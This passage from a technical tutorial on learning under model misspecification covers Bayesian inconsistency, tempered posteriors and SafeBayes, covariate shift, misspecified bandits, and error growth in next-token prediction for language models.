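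Grünwald and Langford also proved an upper bound on the Bayesian error rate. Whenever the Bayesian vote is wrong, the mixture gave the correct label a probability of at most ½, so the mixture's log-loss was at least one bit. The mixture's total log-loss over n examples is at most about nH(μ) bits, so the vote's average error rate cannot stay above H(μ). If the best classifier errs on 5% of examples, the Bayesian error rate can stay close to 14%, but its long-run average cannot exceed 29%.

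The prior is not to blame, because the result holds even if the good classifier starts with 99% of the weight. With that prior and a well-specified model, the posterior would converge to the good classifier. Nor is the problem impossible to learn. A consistent alternative is to choose the classifier c with the smallest value of

(error rate on the sample) + √( (ln(1/P(c)) + ln n) / (2n) ),

where P(c) is its prior weight. After 100 examples, a lucky classifier scores about 0.48. The good classifier scores about 0.36 if its prior weight is ½.

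### Linear regression with uneven noise

The classification problem is artificial, so Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in the published version of their paper, looked for a similar failure in ordinary linear regression. They generated each outcome as

Y = 0.1(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise,

where the inputs were independent standard normal variables. In the well-specified experiment, the noise had variance 1/40. In the misspecified one, a fair coin decided whether an example was easy, with all inputs and the outcome equal to zero, or came from the formula with noise of variance 1/20. The models assumed the same noise variance at every input. They could use the first p variables, for any p from 0 to 50, and had standard priors on p, the coefficients and the variance.

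In both experiments, the best hypothesis uses the four relevant variables and a noise variance of 1/40, and its average squared error is 0.025. Bayesian averaging over the models did very well in the well-specified experiment. In the misspecified one, the posterior moved towards models with many irrelevant variables, even though the easy points lie exactly on the correct regression function. Until about 100 observations, the squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis, and the model's estimate of its own error was too low. These results are averages over 30 runs.

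The posterior eventually recovered with 50 variables but took much longer with up to 100, although the extra variables did no harm in the well-specified experiment. Grünwald and van Ommen inferred, but did not prove, that the posterior would never recover with infinitely many variables. Bayesian ridge regression, which always uses all 50 variables and shrinks their coefficients, also did badly. The 2014 version also reports severe problems for the model-selection criteria AIC and BIC and for several forms of cross-validation.

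### Good forecasts from bad hypotheses

These failures can occur even though Bayes mixtures have small regret. In the regression experiment, the best hypothesis has six parameters (an intercept, four coefficients and the variance), and the mixture's expected regret is at most about 3 ln n, or 14 nats after 100 observations. But the mixture can achieve small or negative regret without the posterior being near θ*, by combining bad hypotheses into a forecast that no single hypothesis could make.

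In the classification example, the lucky classifiers agree on easy examples and disagree on hard ones. The mixture therefore gives one label a high probability on easy examples and each label a probability of about ½ on hard ones. Its log-loss after 100 examples is about 60 bits, compared with 72 for the best hypothesis, so its regret is about −12 bits. The regret keeps falling with more examples, even though the mixture makes 30 errors per 100 examples and the best hypothesis makes 20.

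In the regression experiment, the easy points have a similar effect. For a single hypothesis with noise variance σ²,

expected log-loss = (expected squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²).

With σ² fixed, a lower log-loss means a lower squared error. This need not hold for a mixture, because its variance can change with the input. The hypotheses in the posterior nearly agree at the easy points, where all inputs are zero, but disagree elsewhere, so the mixture's variance is smaller at the easy points.

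Suppose the mixture's variance is 1/400 at the easy points and 1/40 elsewhere, and that its mean is correct at the easy points but off by 0.22 elsewhere. Its log-loss is then 1.15 nats lower than the best hypothesis's on each easy example and 1 nat higher on each of the others. On average, its log-loss is about 0.08 nats lower, but its squared error is 0.05, compared with 0.025 for the best hypothesis.

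Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when the mixture's total log-loss falls below that of the best hypothesis. This can signal misspecification. If a hypothesis drawn from the prior had generated the data, the mixture's loss would be lower than that hypothesis's by K nats or more with probability at most e^(−K). In one run of their experiment, the mixture's loss was more than 30 nats below that of the best hypothesis after about 90 observations.

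Hypercompression requires some average of the hypotheses to be closer to the truth than θ* is, so it cannot persist if the set of distributions is convex. A linear regression model is convex in its coefficients, but its set of distributions is not convex, because the average of two normal distributions with different means is not normal.

### Tempering the likelihood

The proposed repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η below 1:

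posterior weight of θ ∝ (prior weight of θ) × (probability θ gave the data)^η.

Statisticians call this a tempered, fractional or generalised posterior, and they call η the learning rate. It is the ordinary posterior when η = 1, and the data have no effect when η = 0. In the classification example, η = ½ halves the log-loss of the good classifier to 36 bits, while the prior weight of the first lucky classifier still contributes 60 bits, so the posterior favours the good classifier.

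η must be small enough to satisfy the central condition, which under log-loss requires (P_θ(Y)/P_θ*(Y))^η to have an expected value of at most 1 under the true distribution for every θ. Grünwald and van Ommen show that tempering is then equivalent to ordinary Bayesian inference in a different, well-specified model. Each distribution in the new model is the true density multiplied by (P_θ/P_θ*)^η. The condition ensures that its total probability is at most 1, and any missing probability can be assigned to an extra outcome that never occurs. The new model contains the truth because the ratio is 1 at θ*. In Bayes' rule, the true density and P_θ* cancel, leaving the tempered posterior. The standard convergence theorems for well-specified models therefore apply, although convergence may be slower by a factor of about 1/η.

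For the normal model with variance 1 and normal data with variance 9, the condition holds for η up to 1/9. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression model, no fixed η works if the noise variance can be arbitrarily small, because the density at the easy points then grows without limit. They mention that the argument can be modified for such cases.

Convex and well-specified models satisfy the condition with η = 1, but even for them, consistency theorems need fewer assumptions when η is slightly below 1. For example, Barron and Cover's estimator that counts each description length twice corresponds to η = ½.

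Tempering also widens the posterior, whose covariance becomes about J⁻¹/(ηn). With one parameter, η = J/K gives the posterior the correct width. This η is 1/9 in the normal example and 1/5 for the Poisson model with geometric data. With several parameters, a single η may not correct every width. If one parameter needs η = 1/9 and another needs η = 4, then choosing 1/9 makes the second interval six times too wide.

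### SafeBayes

In practice, the learner does not know the right η. Peter Grünwald proposed the SafeBayes algorithm in 2012 to choose it from the data:

1. List candidate values of η. The main regression experiment used 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on, down to 2^(−8).
2. For each candidate, compute the tempered posterior from the first i − 1 examples, for every i from 1 to n.
3. Compute the log-loss of each hypothesis on example i, and average these losses using the posterior weights.
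4. Choose the η with the smallest total over all n examples, taking the largest one if there is a tie.

The third step averages the hypotheses' losses instead of their forecasts. If two equally weighted hypotheses assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the observed outcome, their average forecast has a log-loss of 0.69 nats, but their average log-loss is 1.20. Scoring the average forecast would reward hypercompression and tend to select an η close to 1. The expected average loss cannot be lower than the risk of θ*, so a low total requires a posterior concentrated on good hypotheses. A variant of the algorithm scores the single hypothesis at the posterior mean of the parameters.

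In the misspecified regression experiment, SafeBayes usually chose η close to 0.4 with 100 observations. It needed about twice as many observations as in the well-specified experiment to reach the same squared error, which is reasonable when half of the points carry little information. When the model was well-specified, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. Choosing η by maximising the marginal likelihood, the usual Bayesian approach, failed in the ridge experiment.

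Grünwald's theorem assumes that the ratio between any two hypotheses' densities stays below a fixed limit and that the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses close to θ*. The theorem concerns the average of the n posteriors computed after 1, 2, …, n examples, all using the value η̂ that SafeBayes selects. For every δ > 0, the weight that this average gives to hypotheses with excess risk of at least δ tends to zero with probability 1 as n grows.

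Normal regression models violate the assumption about density ratios, so the theorem does not cover the experiments that motivated it. In the supplementary material to their 2017 paper, Grünwald and van Ommen list a proof for unbounded ratios as a major open problem. They suspect that only the proof requires averaging the posteriors. They also note that the chosen η can depend on the order of the examples, even when the order is arbitrary. The algorithm also needs a lot of computation, since 25 candidate values of η and 100 examples require 2,500 posteriors.

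### Is it better to fix the model?

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their data were "evilly chosen". The easy points are exact copies of one another, and anyone who plotted the data would probably notice them. When the easy points vary slightly, the same problems appear on a smaller scale. They also cite work by Rianne de Heide in which SafeBayes did substantially better than ordinary Bayes on several real data sets. So the problem also occurs in real data, but these examples do not establish how common it is.

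Letting the noise variance depend on the input would be a more direct fix. It would remove the misspecification in the regression experiment and describe the data better, which tempering cannot do. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that rebuilding the model is often the right response, and they suggest treating a small η as a sign that the model needs attention. They argue for tempering when a model is clearly wrong in some respects but contains a good predictor for the task. Grünwald and Langford add that in classification the modeller often has no idea how the noise depends on the input.

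Enlarging the class can also create problems. Making the regression model convex would require mixtures of arbitrarily many normal distributions. In classification, the distribution in the convex hull that is closest to the truth may classify worse than the best classifier in the original class.

### Whether the power changes predictions

Other methods for choosing η have different goals, and a value chosen for one goal may not suit another. Some methods aim for correct coverage, some match the expected information in the tempered and ordinary posteriors, and some minimise an estimate of predictive loss. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) notes that calibrating coverage takes a lot of computation even in simple applications, because it requires refitting the model to many resampled data sets for each candidate η.

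The choice of η may hardly matter for prediction. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that forecasts from tempered posteriors with any η in a fixed positive range become almost identical as n grows, even if the model is misspecified. As the posterior narrows, every forecast approaches that of the maximum likelihood estimate. In simulations with a normal model, they varied η from 0.01 to 100 over 1,000 data sets and found that a wide range of values gave nearly the same accuracy, even at moderate sample sizes. They found the same pattern in a misspecified linear regression.

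For the normal model in the previous section, with variance-9 data and 1,000 observations, exact calculation gives the mixture an excess risk of about 0.0005 nats when η = 1 and −0.031 when η = 1/9. This difference is large compared with the usual excess risk of order 1/n, but it is only about 1% of the approximation error of 2.9 nats. Tempering still leaves the forecast's variance far from 9. McLatchie and colleagues point out that tempering cannot make forecasts well calibrated when the best hypothesis is not.

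Their theorem is consistent with the regression experiments because it assumes that the posterior concentrates near θ*, and the failures in those experiments occurred before this had happened. In the version with 50 variables, it happened after about 100 observations, but no fixed number of observations is enough for every model. McLatchie and colleagues also found that η can affect predictions in small samples. With coin tosses, it still did so for some data sets of 100 observations. They say that their assumptions never hold for Bayesian neural networks.

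When η has little effect on accuracy, optimising it for prediction can give erratic results. In small samples from the normal model, cross-validation often returned either 0 or infinity. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, give conditions under which, no matter how η depends on the data, the moments of the tempered posterior are consistent and its mean is asymptotically normal.

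### Optimising the averaged forecast

SafeBayes tries to find the best single hypothesis. If the goal is a low log-loss, a learner may do better to look for the best average. PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the risk of hypotheses drawn at random from a distribution ρ, helps to explain why the ordinary posterior does not do this. The posterior is the ρ that minimises

E_ρ[total log-loss of θ on the sample] + D(ρ‖prior).

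The first term averages the losses of individual hypotheses. By Jensen's inequality, this average is at least as large as the loss of the averaged forecast, and it can be much larger.

*Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019) shows that the posterior minimises a PAC-Bayes upper bound on the average loss, and that in large samples it approaches a distribution that minimises this loss. If a single hypothesis θ* minimises the loss, that distribution puts all its weight on θ*, even if averaging several hypotheses would predict better. The paper proposes a tighter bound, based on a second-order version of Jensen's inequality, with an extra term that rewards disagreement between hypotheses. This term keeps the learner from always settling on a single hypothesis.

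*PACᵐ-Bayes* (2020) instead draws m hypotheses from ρ, averages their forecasts and takes the log-loss of the result. With m = 1 this is the usual average loss, and as m grows it approaches the loss of the full averaged forecast. For the coins with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and a fair true coin, either coin alone has an expected log-loss of 0.92 nats. If ρ gives them equal weight, the expected loss is 0.92 for m = 1, 0.80 for m = 2, and 0.69 in the limit, which is the lowest possible. Keeping both coins therefore lowers the expected loss only when m is greater than 1. With m = 1, random variation in the data soon makes the posterior drop one of them.

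In the paper's experiments, the new objective produced forecasts closer to the true distribution than other bounds did. Using it for a Bayesian neural network required changing one line of the training loss. But the gain is in log-loss, and squared error may not improve.

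## Shifted inputs, chosen actions and long generated sequences

So far, test examples have come from the same distribution as the training data. When they don't, misspecification can cause much larger errors, because the best hypothesis in a wrong model depends on how often each input occurs, as we saw with cutoffs in the first section. The inputs can change when someone uses the model in a new setting, when the learner chooses its own actions, or when a model continues text it generated.

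### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose Y = x² without noise, the hypotheses are straight lines, and the loss is squared. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is x − 1/6, with an average squared error of 1/180, or about 0.006. If they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best line is 3x − 13/6, with the same error. But if the first line is used on inputs between 1 and 2, its average squared error is 1.34, about 240 times as high. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83, while the true value is 4.

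More data from the range between 0 and 1 would only bring the fitted line closer to x − 1/6. Training equally on both ranges gives a compromise, 2x − 2/3, with an error of 0.089. If the true curve were a straight line, that line would be the best hypothesis on every range.

### Weighting the training examples

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between training and use, but the distribution of outcomes at each input stays the same. Hidetoshi Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied a remedy that multiplies each training example's log-loss by

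w(x) = (density of x among test inputs) / (density of x among training inputs).

An input that is twice as common in testing as in training gets a weight of two. The expected weighted training loss then equals the risk on the test inputs, so with enough data the weighted estimate approaches the best hypothesis for those inputs, even if the model is wrong.

A well-specified model does not need the weights, because the true parameter has the lowest expected log-loss at every input. Tian (2024, *Lecture 3*) credits Shimodaira with the first analysis of this point. Ordinary maximum likelihood therefore approaches the true parameter wherever the training inputs lie, as long as they are varied enough to identify it.

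Weighting can also increase the error due to noise. Suppose that 90% of the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, 10% lie between 1 and 2, and all the test inputs lie between 1 and 2. The weights are then 0 on the lower range and 10 on the upper one, so the learner discards nine-tenths of its data. If the truth is a straight line plus noise of variance σ², the weighted linear fit has an expected excess risk of about 20σ²/n, compared with 6.2σ²/n for the unweighted fit. If the truth is x² plus noise, the unweighted fit has a further excess risk of about 0.28, however large the sample. In this second case, with σ² = 10, the weighted fit has the lower expected excess risk above about 500 examples.

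Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a general version of the well-specified result. For a wide range of smooth parametric models, once n is large enough, the excess risk of unweighted maximum likelihood on the test inputs is at most of order

tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n,

up to a logarithm, where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training and test inputs. I_S⁻¹ measures how inaccurately the training data determine the parameters, and I_T measures how much those inaccuracies matter at the test inputs. The trace is 6.2 in the straight-line example and would be 2 without the shift. In linear regression with d standard normal inputs, moving the mean of the inputs by a distance r raises the trace from d to d + r². With d = 10 and r = 10, the learner needs eleven times as many examples. No other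 learner can improve on this order, even one that knows both input distributions.

For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues show that unweighted maximum likelihood can approach the wrong hypothesis. The weighted version has excess risk of order tr(GH⁻¹)/n if w is bounded, where H is the curvature matrix J for the test inputs and G is the covariance of the weighted gradient. Their proof that this order is the best possible covers only a specially constructed problem. They also argue that the well-specified theory is becoming more relevant because large models can represent almost any distribution at least approximately. However, whether an approximation is good enough depends on where its errors fall.

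### When the new inputs are unknown

Computing the weights requires some knowledge of the test inputs. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) study learning without this knowledge in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. Let g(x) again be the mean of Y at input x, and suppose some hypothesis f̄ lies within ε of g at every input. Its squared distance from g is then at most ε² on any test distribution. Suppose also that no input is more than C times as common in testing as in training.

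Because no input's share grows by more than a factor of C, the squared distance on the test inputs is at most C times the distance in training. For ERM over N hypotheses, this gives a bound of order

Cε² + C ln(N/q)/n

with probability at least 1 − q. The second term vanishes as the sample grows, but the first does not.

Even with only two hypotheses in the class, ERM's error can grow by the full factor C. Let g be ½ everywhere. One hypothesis predicts 0.55 everywhere, so ε is 0.05. The other predicts exactly ½ on 99% of the training inputs and 0.99 on the remaining 1%. Its average squared distance from g is 0.0024, slightly less than the first hypothesis's 0.0025, so ERM with unlimited data chooses it. If every test input comes from the 1%, C is 100 and the average squared distance rises to 0.24.

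Averaging does not solve the problem. Audibert's star estimator would give the two hypotheses roughly equal weight, and its squared distance on the test inputs would be about 0.076, or 30 times ε². Choosing the hypothesis with the smallest maximum error on the sample can fail because of noise. If Y is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the correct prediction of ¼ has a maximum error of ¾, while a prediction of ½ has a maximum error of only ½.

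Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression, which compares every candidate f with every rival h, but only where their predictions differ by at least 3ε. The learner chooses the f that minimises

max over h of (1/n) Σ [ (f(x) − y)² − (h(x) − y)² ],

where the sum covers only the examples with |f(x) − h(x)| ≥ 3ε. Wherever f differs from f̄ by that much, f is at least 2ε from g and f̄ is at most ε from it. At every input that counts, f̄ is therefore closer to the truth, and f cannot make up for large errors in one place with many tiny gains elsewhere. In the example, the two hypotheses differ by only 0.05 on 99% of the training inputs, so the comparison ignores those inputs. On the other 1%, the constant prediction of 0.55 clearly wins.

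The squared distance on the test inputs is then at most

17ε² + (a term of order C ln(N/q)/n).

The shift now multiplies only the term that vanishes with more data. When ε is unknown, a variant of the method chooses the threshold from the data. However, the threshold makes the objective non-smooth and non-convex, and the method does not appear computationally tractable. The guarantee also requires a hypothesis close to g at every input. If the best hypothesis is close only on average over the training inputs, no proper learner can avoid the factor C, because the class might contain only the hypothesis that predicts 0.99 on the 1%.

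### Choosing actions with a wrong reward model

In a bandit problem, the learner chooses which inputs it sees. In each of n rounds, it chooses one of k actions and observes a noisy reward for that action only. Regret here is the expected total reward of always choosing the best action minus the learner's expected total reward, so it compares the learner with the best action instead of the best hypothesis.

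Suppose d features describe each action, and some linear function of the features predicts the expected reward of every action to within ε. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, give an algorithm whose regret is at most of order

√(dn ln(nk)) + ε√d · n ln n.

Per round, the first term falls roughly as 1/√n, while the second stays at ε√d or a little more. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the second term is a loss of about 0.1 per round, ignoring constants and logarithms. An algorithm that is given ε can avoid the factor of ln n in the second term.

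The algorithm works in phases:

1. Choose a small set of informative actions, about 4d ln ln d + 16 of them, and decide what share ρ(a) of the phase to spend on each.
2. Play these actions and fit a linear function to the rewards by least squares.
3. Discard every action whose predicted reward is clearly below the highest prediction.
4. Repeat with the remaining actions in a phase about twice as long.

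A theorem of Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz implies that one can choose a set of actions so that bᵀG⁻¹b is at most 2d for every available action b, where G is the sum of ρ(a)aaᵀ over the chosen actions.

The factor of √d comes from extrapolating from the chosen actions to all the others. Let Δ_a be the linear model's error at action a, which is at most ε in size. These errors change the fitted prediction for action b by

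Σ ρ(a) Δ_a bᵀG⁻¹a ≤ ε Σ ρ(a)|bᵀG⁻¹a| ≤ ε√(bᵀG⁻¹b) ≤ ε√(2d).

Playing an action repeatedly averages out the noise in its rewards but leaves Δ_a unchanged, so longer phases do not reduce this error.

### One good action among a million

No other algorithm can do much better when there are very many actions. Du and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that learning can take exponentially more samples with a good but imperfect representation than with a perfect one. Lattimore and colleagues adapted the argument to bandits.

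The argument relies on high-dimensional spaces having a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. In 10,001 dimensions, there are a million unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are all at most 0.105 in absolute value. Let these vectors be the features of a million actions, one with reward 0.095 and the rest with reward zero. The linear function whose weights are the good action's features multiplied by 0.095 predicts that action's reward exactly. Its predictions for the other actions are within 0.01 of zero, so the linear model is wrong by at most ε = 0.01.

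The learner does not know which action is the good one, and each failed attempt rules out only the action it tried. On average it needs about 500,000 attempts to find the good action, even without noise, and until then it loses 9.5ε in every round. In general, for suitable features, every algorithm has a regret of at least

ε · min(n, (k − 1)/2) · √((d − 1)/(8 ln k))

for some rewards within ε of a linear function. The minimum means that the loss stops accumulating once there are many more rounds than actions, because the learner can then ignore the features and test each action separately. This is no help when the number of actions is enormous or infinite.

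Ordinary regression avoids the factor of √d. If actions arrive at random from a fixed distribution and the learner only has to predict their rewards, least squares has an average squared error of order d/n + ε² under mild conditions. A large error on one action in a million hardly affects this average. But a bandit learner needs to find the action with the highest reward, so an error on that one action can severely harm its performance.

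In reinforcement learning, actions also affect which situations the learner faces later, so the error from misspecification can grow further. Lattimore and colleagues show that a learner that can query a simulator can find a rule for choosing actions whose total reward is within order ε√d/(1 − γ)² of the best possible, where the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0.9, dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies ε√d by 100.

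Better data can remove part of this error. Amortila and colleagues apply disagreement-based regression to learning from a fixed set of past interactions. Suppose each combination of situation and action is at most C times as common under any candidate rule as in the data. Their misspecification term is then of order ε/(1 − γ), whereas the standard algorithm's has an extra factor of √C. If the data meet only the weaker condition of determining the fitted function well, lower bounds like the one for bandits show that a similar extra factor is unavoidable.

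### When the learner does not know ε

The phased algorithm does not need ε as an input, but it requires the same actions to be available in every round. In a contextual bandit, the available actions or their features change between rounds, as when a website chooses an article for each new visitor. LinUCB, a standard algorithm for this problem, chooses the action with the highest plausible reward under a fitted linear model, and it can fail badly when the model is slightly wrong.

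Lattimore and colleagues give a noiseless example with two features, where the linear model has parameters (½, −½). In the first half of the rounds, only one action is available at a time, with features (ε, 0) and (0, ε) in alternate rounds. The model predicts rewards of ε/2 and −ε/2, but its errors of −ε and +ε make the actual rewards −ε/2 and ε/2. LinUCB therefore learns parameters close to (−½, ½). In the second half, it chooses between an action with features (2, 1) and reward ½, and one with features (0, 0) and reward 0. It predicts a reward of about −½ for the first action, so it always chooses the second and gets no data that would correct its estimate. A million rounds are enough for this to happen when ε = 0.1, and a smaller ε only requires more rounds.

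Adding an allowance for model error to each prediction fixes the algorithm, but the size of the allowance depends on ε. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether a learner needs to know ε. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* that it does not, with an algorithm whose regret is of order d√n + ε√d · n, up to logarithms, even with infinitely many actions. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) shows that another contextual algorithm, FALCON+, can fail in a problem with only two actions, and proposes an alternative that adapts to misspecification. *Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) extends the theory to losses that an adversary can change from round to round, with regret of order d²√n + ε√d · n, up to logarithms, again without knowing ε. None of these results removes the loss of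 order ε√d per round.

### Generating a sequence one token at a time

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. In training, the earlier tokens come from real text, but during generation they come from the model itself, so an early mistake can lead to inputs unlike any in the training data. Systems that learn to drive by imitating people have a similar problem when small steering errors gradually take the car off the road.

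Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how far misspecification can explain this growth of errors. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the true distribution P and the model's distribution Q over whole sequences,

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))²,

which is 0 when the distributions are equal and 2 when they do not overlap. If a judge scores each sequence between 0 and 1, the model's average score can fall short of the true distribution's by at most D. A squared distance of 0.01 therefore limits the loss of quality to 0.1. The KL divergence would be a less suitable measure here, because it can be infinite even when the Hellinger distance is tiny.

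Next-token prediction with log-loss is maximum likelihood applied to whole sequences. If the class contains the truth and has N members, D² is at most 2 ln(N/q)/n with probability 1 − q, and the length H of the sequences does not appear. Under misspecification, the guarantees take the form

D²(P, learned model) ≤ (approximation factor) × (lowest D² in the class) + statistical error,

where only the statistical error shrinks with more data. In excess-risk bounds, the factor on the best hypothesis is exactly 1. For next-token prediction, it can grow in proportion to H.

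An example adapted from a proof by Rohatgi and colleagues shows how. Suppose every correct answer has 100 tokens. For 0.1% of prompts it is "b" repeated 100 times, and for the others it is "a" repeated 100 times. The class contains two models:

- Model A answers the common prompts perfectly. On the rare ones, it gives each "b" a probability of only 1/10.
- Model B answers the rare prompts perfectly. On 23% of prompts, all of them common ones, it gets the first token wrong one time in five.

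Model A gives a wrong answer to 0.1% of prompts and Model B to 4.6%. But A's average log-loss is 0.001 × 100 × ln 10, or 0.23 nats per prompt, while B's is 0.23 × ln 1.25, or 0.05 nats. Next-token prediction therefore selects B, however much data is available. If answers were 1,000 tokens long, A's log-loss would be 2.3 nats, and next-token prediction would select even a model that got half of the common prompts wrong over A.

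When A fails on a rare prompt, the log-loss includes a penalty for every token of the answer, although the answer can only be wrong once. Almost all of this loss comes after openings such as "b b b", which A would hardly ever generate. The training data therefore give weight to inputs that rarely occur when A is in use.

Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, for a fixed failure probability, the approximation factor of next-token prediction is at most of order H ln W, where W is the largest ratio between the true probability of a token and the probability that a model in the class gives it. They also proved that the dependence on H ln W is unavoidable for log-loss, so the factor is unbounded when W is unbounded.

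Two changes make the method more reliable but do not remove the factor of H. First, the learner can train on several separate parts of the data and use the rest to choose among the results, because the guarantee for a single training run gets worse in proportion to 1/q. Second, when a small model learns from a larger one whose token probabilities are available, the learner can mix a little of the larger model's probability into each of the small model's forecasts before computing the log-loss, which replaces ln W with ln(Hn).

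### Avoiding the factor of H

With unlimited computing power, a learner can keep the approximation factor below a constant for every H. Rohatgi and colleagues use the ρ-estimator, which Yannick Baraud, Lucien Birgé and Mathieu Sart developed for general problems of density estimation. Like disagreement-based regression, it compares each candidate with every rival. For each training sequence, it computes the ratio r of the probability that the rival gives the whole sequence to the probability that the candidate gives it. The candidate's score is

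(√r − 1)/(√r + 1),

which always lies between −1 and 1. The estimator adds these scores over the sample and picks the candidate with the lowest total against its strongest rival.

In the example, Model A's score against B is almost 1 on a rare prompt, however long the answer. On each of the prompts that B sometimes gets wrong, B's score against A is 0.056. The averages over all prompts are 0.001 for A's failures and 0.013 for B's, so the estimator chooses A. The proof gives an approximation factor of 68. The estimator is hard to compute because the learner has to solve a minimisation and a maximisation at the same time, using products of H probabilities.

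No token-by-token method can match this in general. Rohatgi and colleagues consider any learner that sets its forecast for each position using only the true distribution up to that position and its own earlier forecasts. This includes every method that minimises a sum of token-level losses, provided the model has separate parameters for each position. For some class of models, every such learner has an approximation factor of at least order H, even if it knows the true distribution exactly. However, the best model in their construction has a squared distance of only 2^(−H) from the truth, which is about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 tokens, so multiplying it by 100 would make no practical difference. The example with models A and B does not depend on such tiny errors, but it applies only to log-loss.

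Rohatgi and colleagues analyse autoregressive linear models, which compute token probabilities from a linear combination of fixed features. They show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, essentially no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve an approximation factor that grows more slowly than every power of the sequence length H. The result also covers improper learners, but it does not rule out a factor such as √H.

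For sequences over a two-symbol alphabet, they also give an algorithm that learns m tokens at a time and reduces the factor to order H/m. If the features and parameters are bounded, it runs in polynomial time for any fixed m, but the time grows very quickly with m. Choosing m = H^(1/3) gives a factor of order H^(2/3) in time subexponential in H.

### What this means for language models

These results make it plausible that misspecification contributes to the growth of errors in long generated texts, as some researchers had suggested based on experiments. They also show that more training data would not necessarily help. But they are worst-case theorems about constructed problems and do not measure how much of any real model's error comes from misspecification. A large language model learns its own features and uses the same parameters at every position, so neither the linear models nor the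 separate parameters in the token-by-token lower bound match it closely.

Under this error measure, small errors per token also add up to a large error over a long text. Suppose a model's forecast for each token has a squared Hellinger distance of only 0.001 from the truth, and the tokens are independent. The squared distance for the whole sequence is then 0.79 over 1,000 tokens and 1.99 over 10,000, close to the maximum of 2. At that distance, even an approximation factor of 1 would guarantee almost nothing, and a factor of 68 is useless unless the best model's squared distance for the whole sequence is below about 0.03. Rohatgi and colleagues question whether this notion of misspecification is meaningful for training on general text, and ask whether another could give useful guarantees when the distance is large.

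The theory fits more closely when a small model learns to imitate a larger one, because the target distribution is then known and the small model clearly cannot match it. The cryptographic result does not apply if the learner can see the larger model's token probabilities. In that case, the approximation factor falls to a constant if the learner adds the two models' probabilities for the whole sequence before taking the logarithm, instead of mixing them token by token. Rohatgi and colleagues think this method is probably impractical too, because it is computationally inefficient even for autoregressive linear models.
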